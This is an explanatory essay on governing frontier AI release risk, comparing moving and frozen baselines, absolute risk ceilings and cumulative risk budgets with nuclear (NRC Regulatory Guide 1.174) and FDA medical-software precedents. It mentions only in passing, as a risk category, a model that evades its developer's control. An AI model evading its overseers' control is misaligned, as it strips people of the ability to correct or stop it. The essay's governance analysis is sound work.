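| Small | Above the ceiling | Release 12, from 0.285% to 0.314% | Refuse |
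| Large | Below the ceiling | One release from 0.10% to 0.29% | Refuse |
| Large | Above the ceiling | One release from 0.10% to 0.35% | Refuse |

The ceiling stops risk creep at release 12, three years into the sequence. Under the moving baseline alone, that release and the eight after it would all pass. With the ceiling in place, a looser tolerance would only make the developer reach it sooner, after six releases at 20% instead of eleven at 10%.

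Refusing a single jump to 0.29% needs more justification, because the board would accept nearly the same total after eleven small steps. The board refuses the jump because its risk estimates may be wrong. If each release really adds twice as much risk as the board estimates, a 10% step takes the developer from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the board can learn of its mistake from monitoring and incidents before it approves another. A jump to an estimated 0.29% would really take the developer to 0.48%, far past the ceiling, before anyone could notice.

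This protection depends on time passing between steps. Twelve releases with increases of at most 10% each are enough to reach 0.29%. That takes three years at one release a quarter but only three months at one a week. The board can prevent this by limiting the total increase over any quarter to 10%, however many releases the developer makes.

A ceiling also protects against a badly chosen baseline date. With the baseline frozen at the start, the relative limit of 0.15% is tighter than the ceiling. If the board had waited three years to freeze the baseline, the relative limit would be 0.47%, and the ceiling would stop the developer first.

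### Nuclear plants and Regulatory Guide 1.174

American nuclear plant operators sometimes ask to change their licences in ways that add a little risk, for example by testing some valves less often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how its staff judge these requests in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide uses two measures. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core. Large early release frequency counts only the accidents in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

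| Change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Condition on the plant's total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clear decrease | None | Meets the risk test |
| Increase under 1 in 1,000,000 | No calculation needed | NRC considers it, but the focus shifts to reducing risk if the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | NRC considers it |
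| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Any | NRC would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are all ten times lower, and a change should meet both sets. For approval, the operator must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

The increase a plant may request therefore depends on its existing risk. A plant with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 can apply to add 8 in a million. A plant at 2 in 10,000 would have to reduce that increase to less than 1 in a million or offset it with an improvement elsewhere.

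The guide does not require a plant above 1 in 10,000 to shut down, and it does not forbid such a plant to add risk in very small steps. But an operator may have to explain why it should not reduce the risk if a partial analysis already gives a figure well above the limit, a study of safety margins finds a weakness, or the plant's operating history points to a problem. The NRC can be this lenient because its ceiling is stricter than the legal minimum, known as adequate protection. It decided against letting plants add risk freely down to that minimum because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

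An AI rule that copied the exemption for very small steps would have a gap. The guide's largest normal step is a tenth of its ceiling, and its exempt step is a hundredth. With a ceiling of 0.30%, the invented developer could add up to 0.03 percentage points in one release, and anything under 0.003 points without estimating its total. Each of the first twelve releases in the example adds less than 0.03 points, so the ceiling would still be what stops release 12. But a hundred exempt updates, released weekly over about two years, could add almost another 0.30 points.

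The NRC deals with this by asking operators to track earlier changes. Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes them. For approved or pending changes that the model leaves out, the operator should list each one's calculated risk increase, the equipment affected, the arguments and extra precautions that justified it, and what monitoring has found since. The list also shows whether the operator uses risk analysis to reduce risk or only to justify increases. The guide sets no limit on the sum of the listed increases, so reviewers take the list into account, but it does not decide the case.

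Operators can bundle several changes so that improvements offset increases in risk, but the guide restricts these trades. An operator should not offset extra risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements against unlikely events such as earthquakes. An AI developer might similarly offer better safeguards against biological misuse in return for approval of a model that is better at hacking. A rule based only on total risk would allow the trade even if the estimated benefit of the biological safeguards was little more than a guess.

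The guide plots the increase against the plant's base frequency, which leaves some doubt about whether the ceiling applies before or after the change. If it applied before, a plant just under the ceiling could make one more change of the largest size allowed and finish 10% above it. An AI rule that copies the scheme should apply the ceiling to total risk after the release.

### When the applicant is also the judge

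The guide deliberately leaves its boundaries imprecise. An operator slightly over a limit can argue that its analysis was too pessimistic or that the numbers leave out some benefit, and the staff examine a request more closely as it nears a boundary. This works because the reviewers are independent of the applicant. When operators approve their own changes, the guide removes this flexibility, and a change that exceeds the limits has to go to the NRC.

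The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let operators approve more changes themselves by using calculated risk to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of accidents or equipment failures. The numerical limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that advises the agency. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to core damage frequency, and the cumulative risk would have to be below 1 in 10,000. The limits for large early releases are again ten times lower.

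Both conditions apply to every change, so this is the two-part rule without the exemption for very small steps. A plant at 5 in 100,000 could approve about a hundred of the largest permitted changes before reaching the ceiling.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal but finds that the draft guidance gives operators too little help with one task. Besides meeting the numerical limits, they would have to judge whether they had kept enough safety margin and enough layers of protection. At present, NRC staff check those judgements when they review a request. The committee recommends that the agency concentrate on them in its first audits of self-approved changes.

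AI developers mostly approve their own models, so the self-approval version is the better template for them. It sets sharp limits, leaves no room to argue that a release over the limit should count as under it, and has outsiders audit the judgements that the numbers do not cover.

### Choosing the level

The NRC's ceiling goes back to a 1986 policy that accidents at nuclear plants should add at most 0.1% to the other risks that people face. No government has adopted a comparable policy for AI. Later proposals start from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, in which Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare how other industries set their limits.

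Whoever sets a ceiling has to decide what it covers before choosing the number. The number should be lower if the ceiling covers a shorter period or fewer dangers. A one-year period fits business planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The ceiling probably has to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally. It also needs a rule about which causes of harm count. For example, it might include an attack that someone planned with a model's help but exclude harm to workers whose jobs AI replaces.

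Regulators have set the ceiling in three ways. Some base it on the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied a number from another industry or country, and for AI that method gives very different answers depending on the source. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

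If the catastrophe in the invented example killed 1,000 people, a ceiling of 0.30% would be 30 times the British level and three million times the Swiss one. Even the developer's starting risk of 0.10% would be ten times the British level.

Greater benefits could justify a higher limit for AI. Maritime regulators used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death. They measured benefit by airline revenue. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that this method would undercount AI's benefits, because a scientific advance may earn its developer little. A board that wanted a ceiling of 0.30% would still need an estimate of benefits large enough to justify the gap between that ceiling and other industries' limits.

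Dangers that predate AI pose a further difficulty. A ceiling on all cyberattacks would count many that have nothing to do with AI, so a developer could be over the limit before it released anything. The ceiling can instead apply to all the risk that AI adds to a world without it. In practice, this means freezing a pre-AI baseline and allowing a fixed increase over it, with the size of the increase set by what society will accept. For loss of control, where the risk without AI is zero, a ceiling on total risk and a ceiling on added risk are identical.

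*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using a risk ceiling mainly to set capability thresholds. It does not recommend that developers let the ceiling decide releases yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. To set a capability threshold, a company chooses the risk it will accept, models how a dangerous ability could lead to harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the modelled risk would exceed the ceiling without further safeguards. Testers check for that level of ability, which is easier than estimating the probability of harm for each new model.

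If a company sets each threshold by judgement, it can accidentally tolerate ten times more risk in one area than in another. The indirect method prevents this by deriving the thresholds for hacking, biology and loss of control from the same ceiling. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide later that a model's risk was acceptable. However, a ceiling gives the developer a reason to estimate the risk as low as possible, so outsiders need to check the estimate as well as the decision.

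A ceiling can also have several levels. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. They suggest tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each tied in advance to particular safeguards. The tiers should rest on numbers where possible. Where the uncertainty is too large, a written scenario can replace the numbers. A system would be in the top tier if the whole scenario came true, and in a lower tier if there were partial signs of it.

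Tiers work well with the two-part rule. The invented board could allow 10% increases while the total is below 0.20%, allow 5% increases between 0.20% and 0.30%, and accept only reductions above 0.30%. Reviewers would then examine the releases closest to the ceiling most carefully, as they do at nuclear plants.

Caputo and colleagues describe the choice of levels as an important political question that governments have left to the companies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* regards regulators as the most legitimate body to make that choice. Who chooses matters more for a ceiling than for a relative test, because people who live with the risk should have a say in how much is acceptable, whereas the tolerance in a relative test can be mistaken for a technical setting.

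### Ceilings that companies and laws have set

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the commitment lets companies define these thresholds by a model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating a probability.

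Most have done so. For SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

No company scored as high as 25% on defining its "risk tolerance", the paper's term for the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry over time. Without a stated ceiling, outsiders could not easily tell that this had happened.

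The companies could not solve this by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54% overall. Its lowest score on the four parts of the assessment would be 39%, for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers these limits.

The scores reflect what companies promise in their policies, not what they do. The scoring also involves judgement, and some of the scorers had helped write the standard they applied. Several companies have changed their policies since. This finding is more reliable than the overall percentages because it is easy to check whether a policy states a maximum probability.

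Legislators have defined how severe a catastrophe must be but have set no numerical limit on its probability. California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't specify a probability. New York's RAISE Act uses the same harm levels and also sets no probability limit.

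SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state can therefore hold a developer to a ceiling only if the developer has written one, and the SaferAI scores suggest that almost none have.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic uses a similar scale. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block only models that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and a federal judge would decide. Any severity limit excludes harms just below it, but the bigger problem is that this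 one leaves out probability. On severity alone, a model with a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing 60 people looks the same as one with a chance of one in ten million.

The legal definitions are still useful because a ceiling needs a definition of catastrophe as well as a permitted probability. The invented board could cap the chance of an incident that meets California's definition at 0.30% per year. But a probability suited to an incident with 51 deaths would be far too high for one with a million. Regulators of other industries commonly set several limits, with a lower permitted probability for each higher death toll, and an AI ceiling should probably work the same way.

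### Drifting up to the ceiling

The two-part rule allows every developer to move up to the ceiling and stay there. The invented developer reaches 0.285% in under three years, and its rivals have good reason to move up too. A board should therefore set the ceiling at a level it would accept as normal, not one it expects developers to approach only rarely. A yearly ceiling also does not limit total risk over time. A developer that stays at 0.30% a year for ten years runs about a 3% chance of catastrophe.

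Many industries guard against drift by adding a second, lower threshold. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this test is vague, makes firms too cautious and discourages innovation. But it would at least require an AI developer to justify using the space below the ceiling. The NRC's guide has a milder version, in which an operator that proposes to add risk should describe a proportionate benefit.

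### A ceiling on one model instead of the total

If the 0.30% ceiling applies to each model separately, the invented developer could keep four models in service at 0.29% each, for a combined yearly chance of almost 1.2%. Even if each developer counts all of its models together, ten developers at 0.30% would have a combined chance of about 3% a year.

The nuclear ceiling also applies to each reactor separately. A hundred reactors at the limit would together have about a 1% chance per year of core damage. Society may tolerate that because most accidents that damage a core do not cause a large early release, and the worst harm falls near the plant, whereas a misused AI model can do harm anywhere.

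Separate ceilings for separate dangers add up in the same way. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from falling debris, toxic gas and the blast. The FAA later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is slightly looser than the old limits combined but sets the total risk to the public explicitly. Three AI ceilings of 0.30%, for biology, hacking and loss of control, would allow a total of 0.90% even though nobody had chosen that number.

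A ceiling on the whole field would close these gaps, but the risk each developer could add would then depend on what its rivals had already released, and the first to release would be allowed the most. Letting developers include competitors' future models in their own calculations poses a similar danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A shared ceiling therefore needs an advance agreement on how to divide it among developers.

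### When the risk is already too high

Suppose the invented board makes its first careful estimate after release 11 and finds that the yearly chance is 0.45%, not 0.285%. A relative test with a 10% tolerance would approve a next release with a yearly chance of up to 0.495%, even though the board should be asking whether to withdraw the current model. The FDA's comparisons of hip implants had this fault, because the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL began with devices that surgeons had abandoned.

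The ceiling stops that release, but it also stops improvements if applied mechanically. If the developer had a replacement model at 0.40%, the ceiling would block it and leave the more dangerous model in service. The NRC avoids this by treating any change that clearly reduces risk as passing the test, whatever the plant's total risk. An AI rule needs the same exception and a deadline for getting back under the ceiling. Without the deadline, a developer whose quarterly releases each cut the risk by 1% would win approval every time and still take about ten years to get from 0.45% to 0.30%.

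An approval rule also takes effect only when a developer applies for approval. A developer whose total risk exceeds the ceiling never triggers the rule if it releases nothing new, even though its existing models continue to create risk. The board therefore has to estimate total risk on a fixed schedule and needs the power to order stronger safeguards or the withdrawal of a model between releases. It can't enforce these orders on copies people have already downloaded, so it should leave a wider margin below the ceiling when it approves a model with downloadable weights.

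## Checking each update against every earlier version

A moving baseline allows risk to creep up, while a frozen one lets a developer undo every improvement made since the baseline date. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for a rule that avoids both problems. They simulated several ways of approving updates to medical AI software, including one that tests each update against every previously approved version.

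Feng and colleagues had in mind software such as ContaCT, which reads brain scans and alerts a specialist when it finds signs of a blocked vessel. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers of such products write down in advance how they would check future updates, then release the updates without a separate review of each one, but it did not specify the check. Feng and colleagues took their name for the danger, "bio-creep", from drug trials, in which a new drug sometimes only has to be not much worse than the current one. They thought the danger was greater for software because a manufacturer can change it so easily.

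### The acceptability test

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a detection program catches, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. An update is acceptable compared with an earlier version if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises. The simulations use a margin of 0.05.

This is stricter than the invented developer's 10% rule because an update has to improve something, but creep can still happen. Suppose a program starts at 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity. An update with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.81 is acceptable. A second update at 0.77 on both measures is also acceptable if the approver compares it with the first update, because sensitivity rises by 0.01 and specificity falls by only 0.04. But the second update is worse than the original on both measures. Ten such pairs of updates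 would lower both measures from 0.80 to 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The approver has to estimate the true figures from a sample of patients whose condition is known. The approver starts by assuming that the update is unacceptable, and approves it only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. A manufacturer with too few patients is therefore refused. If the approver instead accepted every update that had not been shown to be worse, a manufacturer could pass by collecting very little data.

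An unacceptable update will sometimes pass by luck. The simpler rules in the study allow this in 5% of tests. This error probability of 0.05 is unrelated to the margin of 0.05, which is an amount of accuracy.

### Last version, first version or all versions

| Rule | The update must be acceptable compared with | How far accuracy can fall, barring test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | The version now in use | No limit |
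| First version | The original | 0.05 below the original |
| All versions | Every version approved so far | 0.05 below the best level that any approved version reached |

The limit in the bottom row follows from the definition, because an update within 0.05 of every approved version is also within 0.05 of the best one on each measure separately. The baseline under the all-versions rule can therefore rise but never fall.

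The study also includes two reference cases, a manufacturer that releases every update without a test and one that never updates at all.

### An error budget that refills

The risk of approving an unacceptable update grows with the number of updates tested. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable update, a manufacturer that submits 20 such updates can expect to get one through. The all-versions rule limits wrong approvals with an error budget. In the simulations, the budget allows at most 0.2 expected wrong approvals in any window of 15 time points, with one new update at each point, so the chance of at least one wrong approval in a window is at most 20%.

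The budget works as follows.

1. When an update arrives, the approver assigns it a share of the allowance. An even split over 15 updates would give each about 0.013, and that is the most chance an unacceptable update has of passing.
2. New patient data come in at every time point, and the approver looks at the results each time until a deadline, five points later in most of the simulations. The share has to cover all of these looks, since each one is another opportunity for a lucky result.
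3. At each look the approver compares the update with the oldest approved version first and works forward, stopping at the first failure. The share does not have to be split among these comparisons. An unacceptable update must pass all of them, including the first one it ought to fail, and its chance of passing that one is no larger than the share.
4. Once the window has moved past the test's deadline, the share returns to the allowance and the approver can spend it on a new update.

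Because of the third step, a long history of versions does not use up the error budget, but good updates need more data to pass. With a share of 0.013 instead of 0.05, a standard one-sided test needs about 50% more cases to have an 80% chance of recognising a good update.

If the window never ends, the approver never gets back the shares it has used. The 0.2 has to cover an unlimited number of updates, so the shares must shrink toward zero. Suppose each update gets half of what is left. The first gets 0.1, the tenth gets 0.0002 and the twentieth gets 0.0000002. The tenth needs about three times as many cases as a test at 0.05, and the twentieth nearly six times as many. Eventually even a clear improvement cannot pass with the data available. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the Greek letter they use for the error rate.

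A refilling budget limits how often the approver makes mistakes but not how much harm those mistakes do, because a wrongly approved version can stay in use long after its share of the budget has returned. A cumulative risk budget cannot refill on the same terms because it limits harm.

Feng and colleagues also test a more generous variant, in which the manufacturer earns extra allowance each time an update is shown to be better than the previous best. They tie the reward to proven improvements rather than approvals because a manufacturer could accumulate approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

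### What the simulations found

Each simulation ran 50 times. The first was designed to cause creep over 200 time points. Every proposed update lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the two measures alternated between losing and gaining. In the second, updates improved for 15 time points and then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement.

| Rule | Steadily worsening updates: final specificity / sensitivity | Alternating gains and losses: final specificity / sensitivity |
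|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Last version | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| First version | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| All versions | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

When updates got steadily worse, the last-version rule approved about nine. The final program missed 73 more cases than the original per 1,000 patients with the disease, and raised 68 more false alarms per 1,000 patients without it. The first-version and all-versions rules each approved about one update, and accuracy stayed near 0.78.

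The second simulation shows the weakness of a frozen baseline. The program started at 0.697 and could reach about 0.80, but under the first-version rule it fell back to 0.749 because updates that undid part of the gain were still better than the original. The rule approved 42 updates. An approval is wrong if it makes the program unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, and the rule made an average of 6.3 wrong approvals in its worst window of 15 points.

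The last-version rule did slightly better than the all-versions rule here because it allows a higher chance of error in each test, so good updates pass more easily. It also avoided creep, probably because both measures fell together during the declines. An update that is worse on both measures cannot show the improvement the test requires. A moving baseline is most dangerous when each update gains less on one measure than it loses on another.

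Caution has a price in delay. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained its program on a growing set of patients over 40 time points. All the rules that allowed updates ended at about 0.95 to 0.96, but the average accuracy along the way differed:

- 0.928 specificity and 0.922 sensitivity with no test;
- 0.879 and 0.840 with the last-version rule;
- 0.858 and 0.825 with the all-versions rule.

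In a fourth experiment, each proposal was four percentage points better than the version in use, which is the hardest case for a rule that approves updates slowly. The all-versions rule averaged 0.753 on each measure over the run, and the last-version rule averaged about 0.770. The paper's text describes a 4% gap between the final programs, but its table gives about 0.80 for every rule that allowed updates.

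These results come from simulated manufacturers, the first of which was designed to defeat the last-version rule. They show that creep can happen under a reasonable-looking test, but not how often real manufacturers would cause it.

### When conditions shift

The guarantee assumes that patients and diseases stay the same. In the last simulation, which dropped this assumption, accuracy rose and fell in waves over 100 time points, and every proposed update was worse on average than the version in use.

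The all-versions rule still worked if the accuracy of all versions rose and fell together. Final accuracy under the rule was 0.651, the same as for a manufacturer that never updated. Conditions had become harder, but this had not let any bad update through.

The protection failed when the versions' waves were out of step, because a worse update then looked better at certain times. The program under the all-versions rule ended at 0.632 specificity and 0.633 sensitivity, while the original would have scored 0.772 and 0.773. Those final figures overstate the gap because they depend on where each version was in its wave at the end. Averaged over the whole run, the rule, which was designed to prevent deterioration, still did worse than leaving the software alone, but by less, at 0.687 against about 0.71.

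No adjustment to the error budget helps when the ranking of versions changes over time, because past data are then a poor guide to which version will be better next month. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying on the rule. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), accepts that the earlier method controls errors only if the data follow the same distribution throughout, and argues for new methods when the distribution changes.

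According to the 2019 study, it is also unlikely that any automatic rule can both limit errors forever and approve good updates quickly. The study suggests having human experts do a full review every couple of years and using the automatic rule for updates in between.

### Testing on the same data again

The 2019 rules require new patient data for each test. Labelled medical data are expensive, so a manufacturer may want to test its fifth update on the data it used for the first four. But the manufacturer learns something about the test set from each result, so later updates can fit the test set without getting any better on real patients.

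*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has four co-authors from the FDA, simulated a developer that started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer submitted 50 changes to a single test set of 100 cases and kept changing the model in whatever direction won approval. With a 10% error rate for each test and no correction for repeated testing, at least one worse model won approval 75% of the time. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random sick patient a higher risk score than a random healthy one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had improved by at least 0.02, when it had dropped by 0.025 on average.

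Their remedy has two parts. The developer learns only whether each update was approved, not how it scored. The approver also limits the chance of any wrong approval over the whole series, which takes some care because each update can depend on all the earlier verdicts. With 15 updates, the possible sequences of verdicts could lead to 32,767 different tests, and splitting a 10% limit evenly among them allows each test only about a 0.0003% chance of a wrong approval.

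Feng and colleagues' methods approve more updates under the same allowance by recycling each approved update's share for later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive updates, and in one version the developer writes down in advance how it expects to produce its updates. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, the even split approved two on average, recycling alone approved 4.5 and the version with the advance plan approved 5.5. The final models had an AUC of about 0.75 under the even split and 0.80 with the advance plan. The ranking was the same on records from real intensive-care patients, though the gaps were smaller. All the corrected methods kept the chance of a wrong approval at or below 10%.

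### American rules for planned changes

In December 2022 Congress gave the 2019 idea a legal basis. The FDA can now authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission. Under the U.S. Code, only the version authorised before any planned changes can serve as the predicate for a new device. This rule freezes the baseline, but only for changes made under a plan. Devices cleared one by one can still serve as predicates for later ones, so a chain like the one behind the ASR XL hip implant remains possible.

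Even under a plan, the baseline can eventually change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a modified version can become a predicate once the agency clears it in a later submission. When reviewing that submission, the FDA does not intend to reassess whether the changes made under the plan were adequate. It asks only for a summary of them and enough information to understand how the device now performs. A weakness in the plan could therefore carry over into the next baseline.

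The non-binding guidance recommends three documents: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact. The protocol should test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. In one FDA example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. However many updates there are, the monitor's ability to detect unstable patients must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

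Testing an update against only the first and previous versions leaves a gap that the all-versions rule closes. Suppose software improves from 0.70 to 0.80 on both measures and then declines through small trades like those in the first simulation. Each step is acceptable compared with the previous version, and every version above 0.70 is acceptable compared with the first, so the whole gain can disappear. The impact assessment might reveal this, because it must describe the cumulative effect of all the planned changes, but the manufacturer writes it before making any of them.

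The guidance is less exact about statistical error. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will avoid learning too much about the data, but it does not prescribe a method or an error budget. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may retest if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, though each retest is another chance to pass by luck. The FDA also recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes, which makes an error budget easier to write because the approver knows roughly how many tests it has to cover.

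The FDA asks for the same three parts in the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Other countries may follow, as the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finished a document on how agencies can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Rules for generative AI devices are much less settled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

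### What carries over to frontier models

The choice of comparison carries over most easily. When risk is a single number, testing against all earlier versions is the same as testing against the least risky version approved so far. In the earlier example, a new safeguard halves the invented developer's starting risk to 0.05%. If each later release then raises risk by 10% over the one before, and the tolerance is 10%, the last-version rule would approve every release. The first-version rule would approve eight, the last at 0.107%. The all-versions rule would approve one, at 0.055%, and then require further safeguards.

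Under such a rule, a developer that proves its risk has fallen also lowers its own limit, so it might delay a safeguard until it needed one to win approval for a release. An approver could counter this by rewarding proven improvements, as the 2019 study does with extra error allowance. An underestimate could also set the limit too low. If the board estimated one model's risk at 0.03% when it was really 0.05%, it would hold every later release to a limit that no model had ever met. The board should therefore tighten the limit only when it has good evidence that risk has fallen.

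Comparing an update with every earlier version also takes more work for frontier models than for medical software. A medical software company can easily run ten old programs on the same scans. A frontier developer can do the same with automated tests if it has archived its models, but a study of how much a model helps people would need a separate group of participants for each version. Testing against only the safest earlier model for each danger would give nearly the same protection, provided the developer knows which model that is.

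The statistics carry over much less well, because the medical rules depend on labelled cases. In the simulations, hundreds of patients with known diagnoses arrive at most time points, so the approver can count the program's mistakes. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way. To distinguish a yearly chance of 0.10% from one of 0.11% by counting, with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the board would have to observe each model for more than a million years. The board therefore has to measure something else, such as performance on dangerous tasks. An error budget for those tests covers only errors in judging test performance, not the chance that the tests are a poor guide to catastrophe.

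New data do not arrive steadily for frontier models either. Developers often run the same question sets on one model after another, the situation the 2022 paper considers. Its remedy, revealing only the verdict, works only if someone other than the developer holds the test. A developer that runs its own evaluations sees every score and answer, so it would need fresh questions to get the same protection.

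The size of the error budget also needs rethinking. An allowance of 0.2 per 15 updates permits an average of one wrong approval in every 75 updates, or one in about 19 years of quarterly releases but one in less than a year and a half of weekly releases. That rate may be far too high for a developer that has published a model's weights, because it cannot take them back, whereas a hospital can usually return to the previous version of a scan reader.

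Changing conditions are probably normal for frontier models. A new tool that lets models work on a task for days could make a previously harmless model more dangerous than its successor, so the ranking from the original approval tests would no longer hold. An approver can retest the old and new models under current conditions on a schedule, as well as when a release is due.

In the FDA's patient monitor example, the retrained software turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable, an ability the plan did not mention. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan has no test for it. Frontier models also gain abilities that their developers did not plan, and a comparison with earlier versions covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test.

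## Setting a cumulative risk budget and dividing it

A developer that stays just under a ceiling passes the check every year, while the chance that a catastrophe has happened keeps growing. A cumulative risk budget limits the total risk over a whole period, and each model uses up part of the budget for as long as the model is in use.

The budget is counted in hazard. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add over time, but probabilities do not. Two periods that each carry a 50% chance of catastrophe give a 75% chance overall, because the second period matters only if the first ended safely. In hazard terms each period contributes 0.693, and the sum of 1.386 converts back to 75%. If H is the cumulative hazard, meaning the sum of all the hazard in the period, the probability of catastrophe is

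P = 1 − e^(−H)

At low levels, cumulative hazard and probability are nearly the same. A cumulative hazard of 1% gives a probability of 0.995%, so a board with a small risk budget can add up yearly probabilities with little error.

Suppose the invented developer's board allows a cumulative hazard of 1% over ten years. The developer starts at 0.10% a year, so the first quarter uses 0.025%. Each quarter's release then raises the rate by 10%, and after sixteen quarters the developer has used 0.90%. The 17th quarter would use another 0.115%, but only 0.10% is left, so the budget runs out in that quarter, a little over four years in. After that, the developer breaks the rule every month it keeps the same models in use.

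| Rule that governs releases | Yearly chance of catastrophe | How long a 1% budget lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No increase allowed | Stays at 0.10% | 10 years |
| Frozen baseline, 50% tolerance | Rises to 0.146% and stays there | 7.0 years |
| Moving baseline with a 0.30% ceiling | Rises to 0.285% and stays there | 4.6 years |
| Moving baseline only | Rises 10% a quarter | 4.2 years |

In the first row, no model is riskier than the last, so the developer would never reach a ceiling of 0.30%, yet it uses up the whole budget in ten years. Ten such developers sharing one budget would use it up in a year. The ceiling in the third row makes the budget last only about five months longer than it would with no ceiling.

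A budget alone would let the developer use up the whole 1% in a single quarter, a rate of 4% a year. A board that wants to limit both total risk and the peak rate of risk therefore needs a budget and a ceiling.

### What the AI proposals limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written for SaferAI by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), treats the most risk a developer will accept as a budget that the developer may "spend" on building models. The developer divides this budget among capabilities, guided by experts and by the benefits it expects. A developer that concentrates on coding might give a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks.

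Risk models then turn each share into a pair of limits, one on ability and one on safeguards. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would need a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of risk, ability and safeguards determine the third. Few safeguards exist against the worst dangers, so in practice a developer would mostly have to limit what its models can do. If it could not reach the required safeguards, it would have to pause development.

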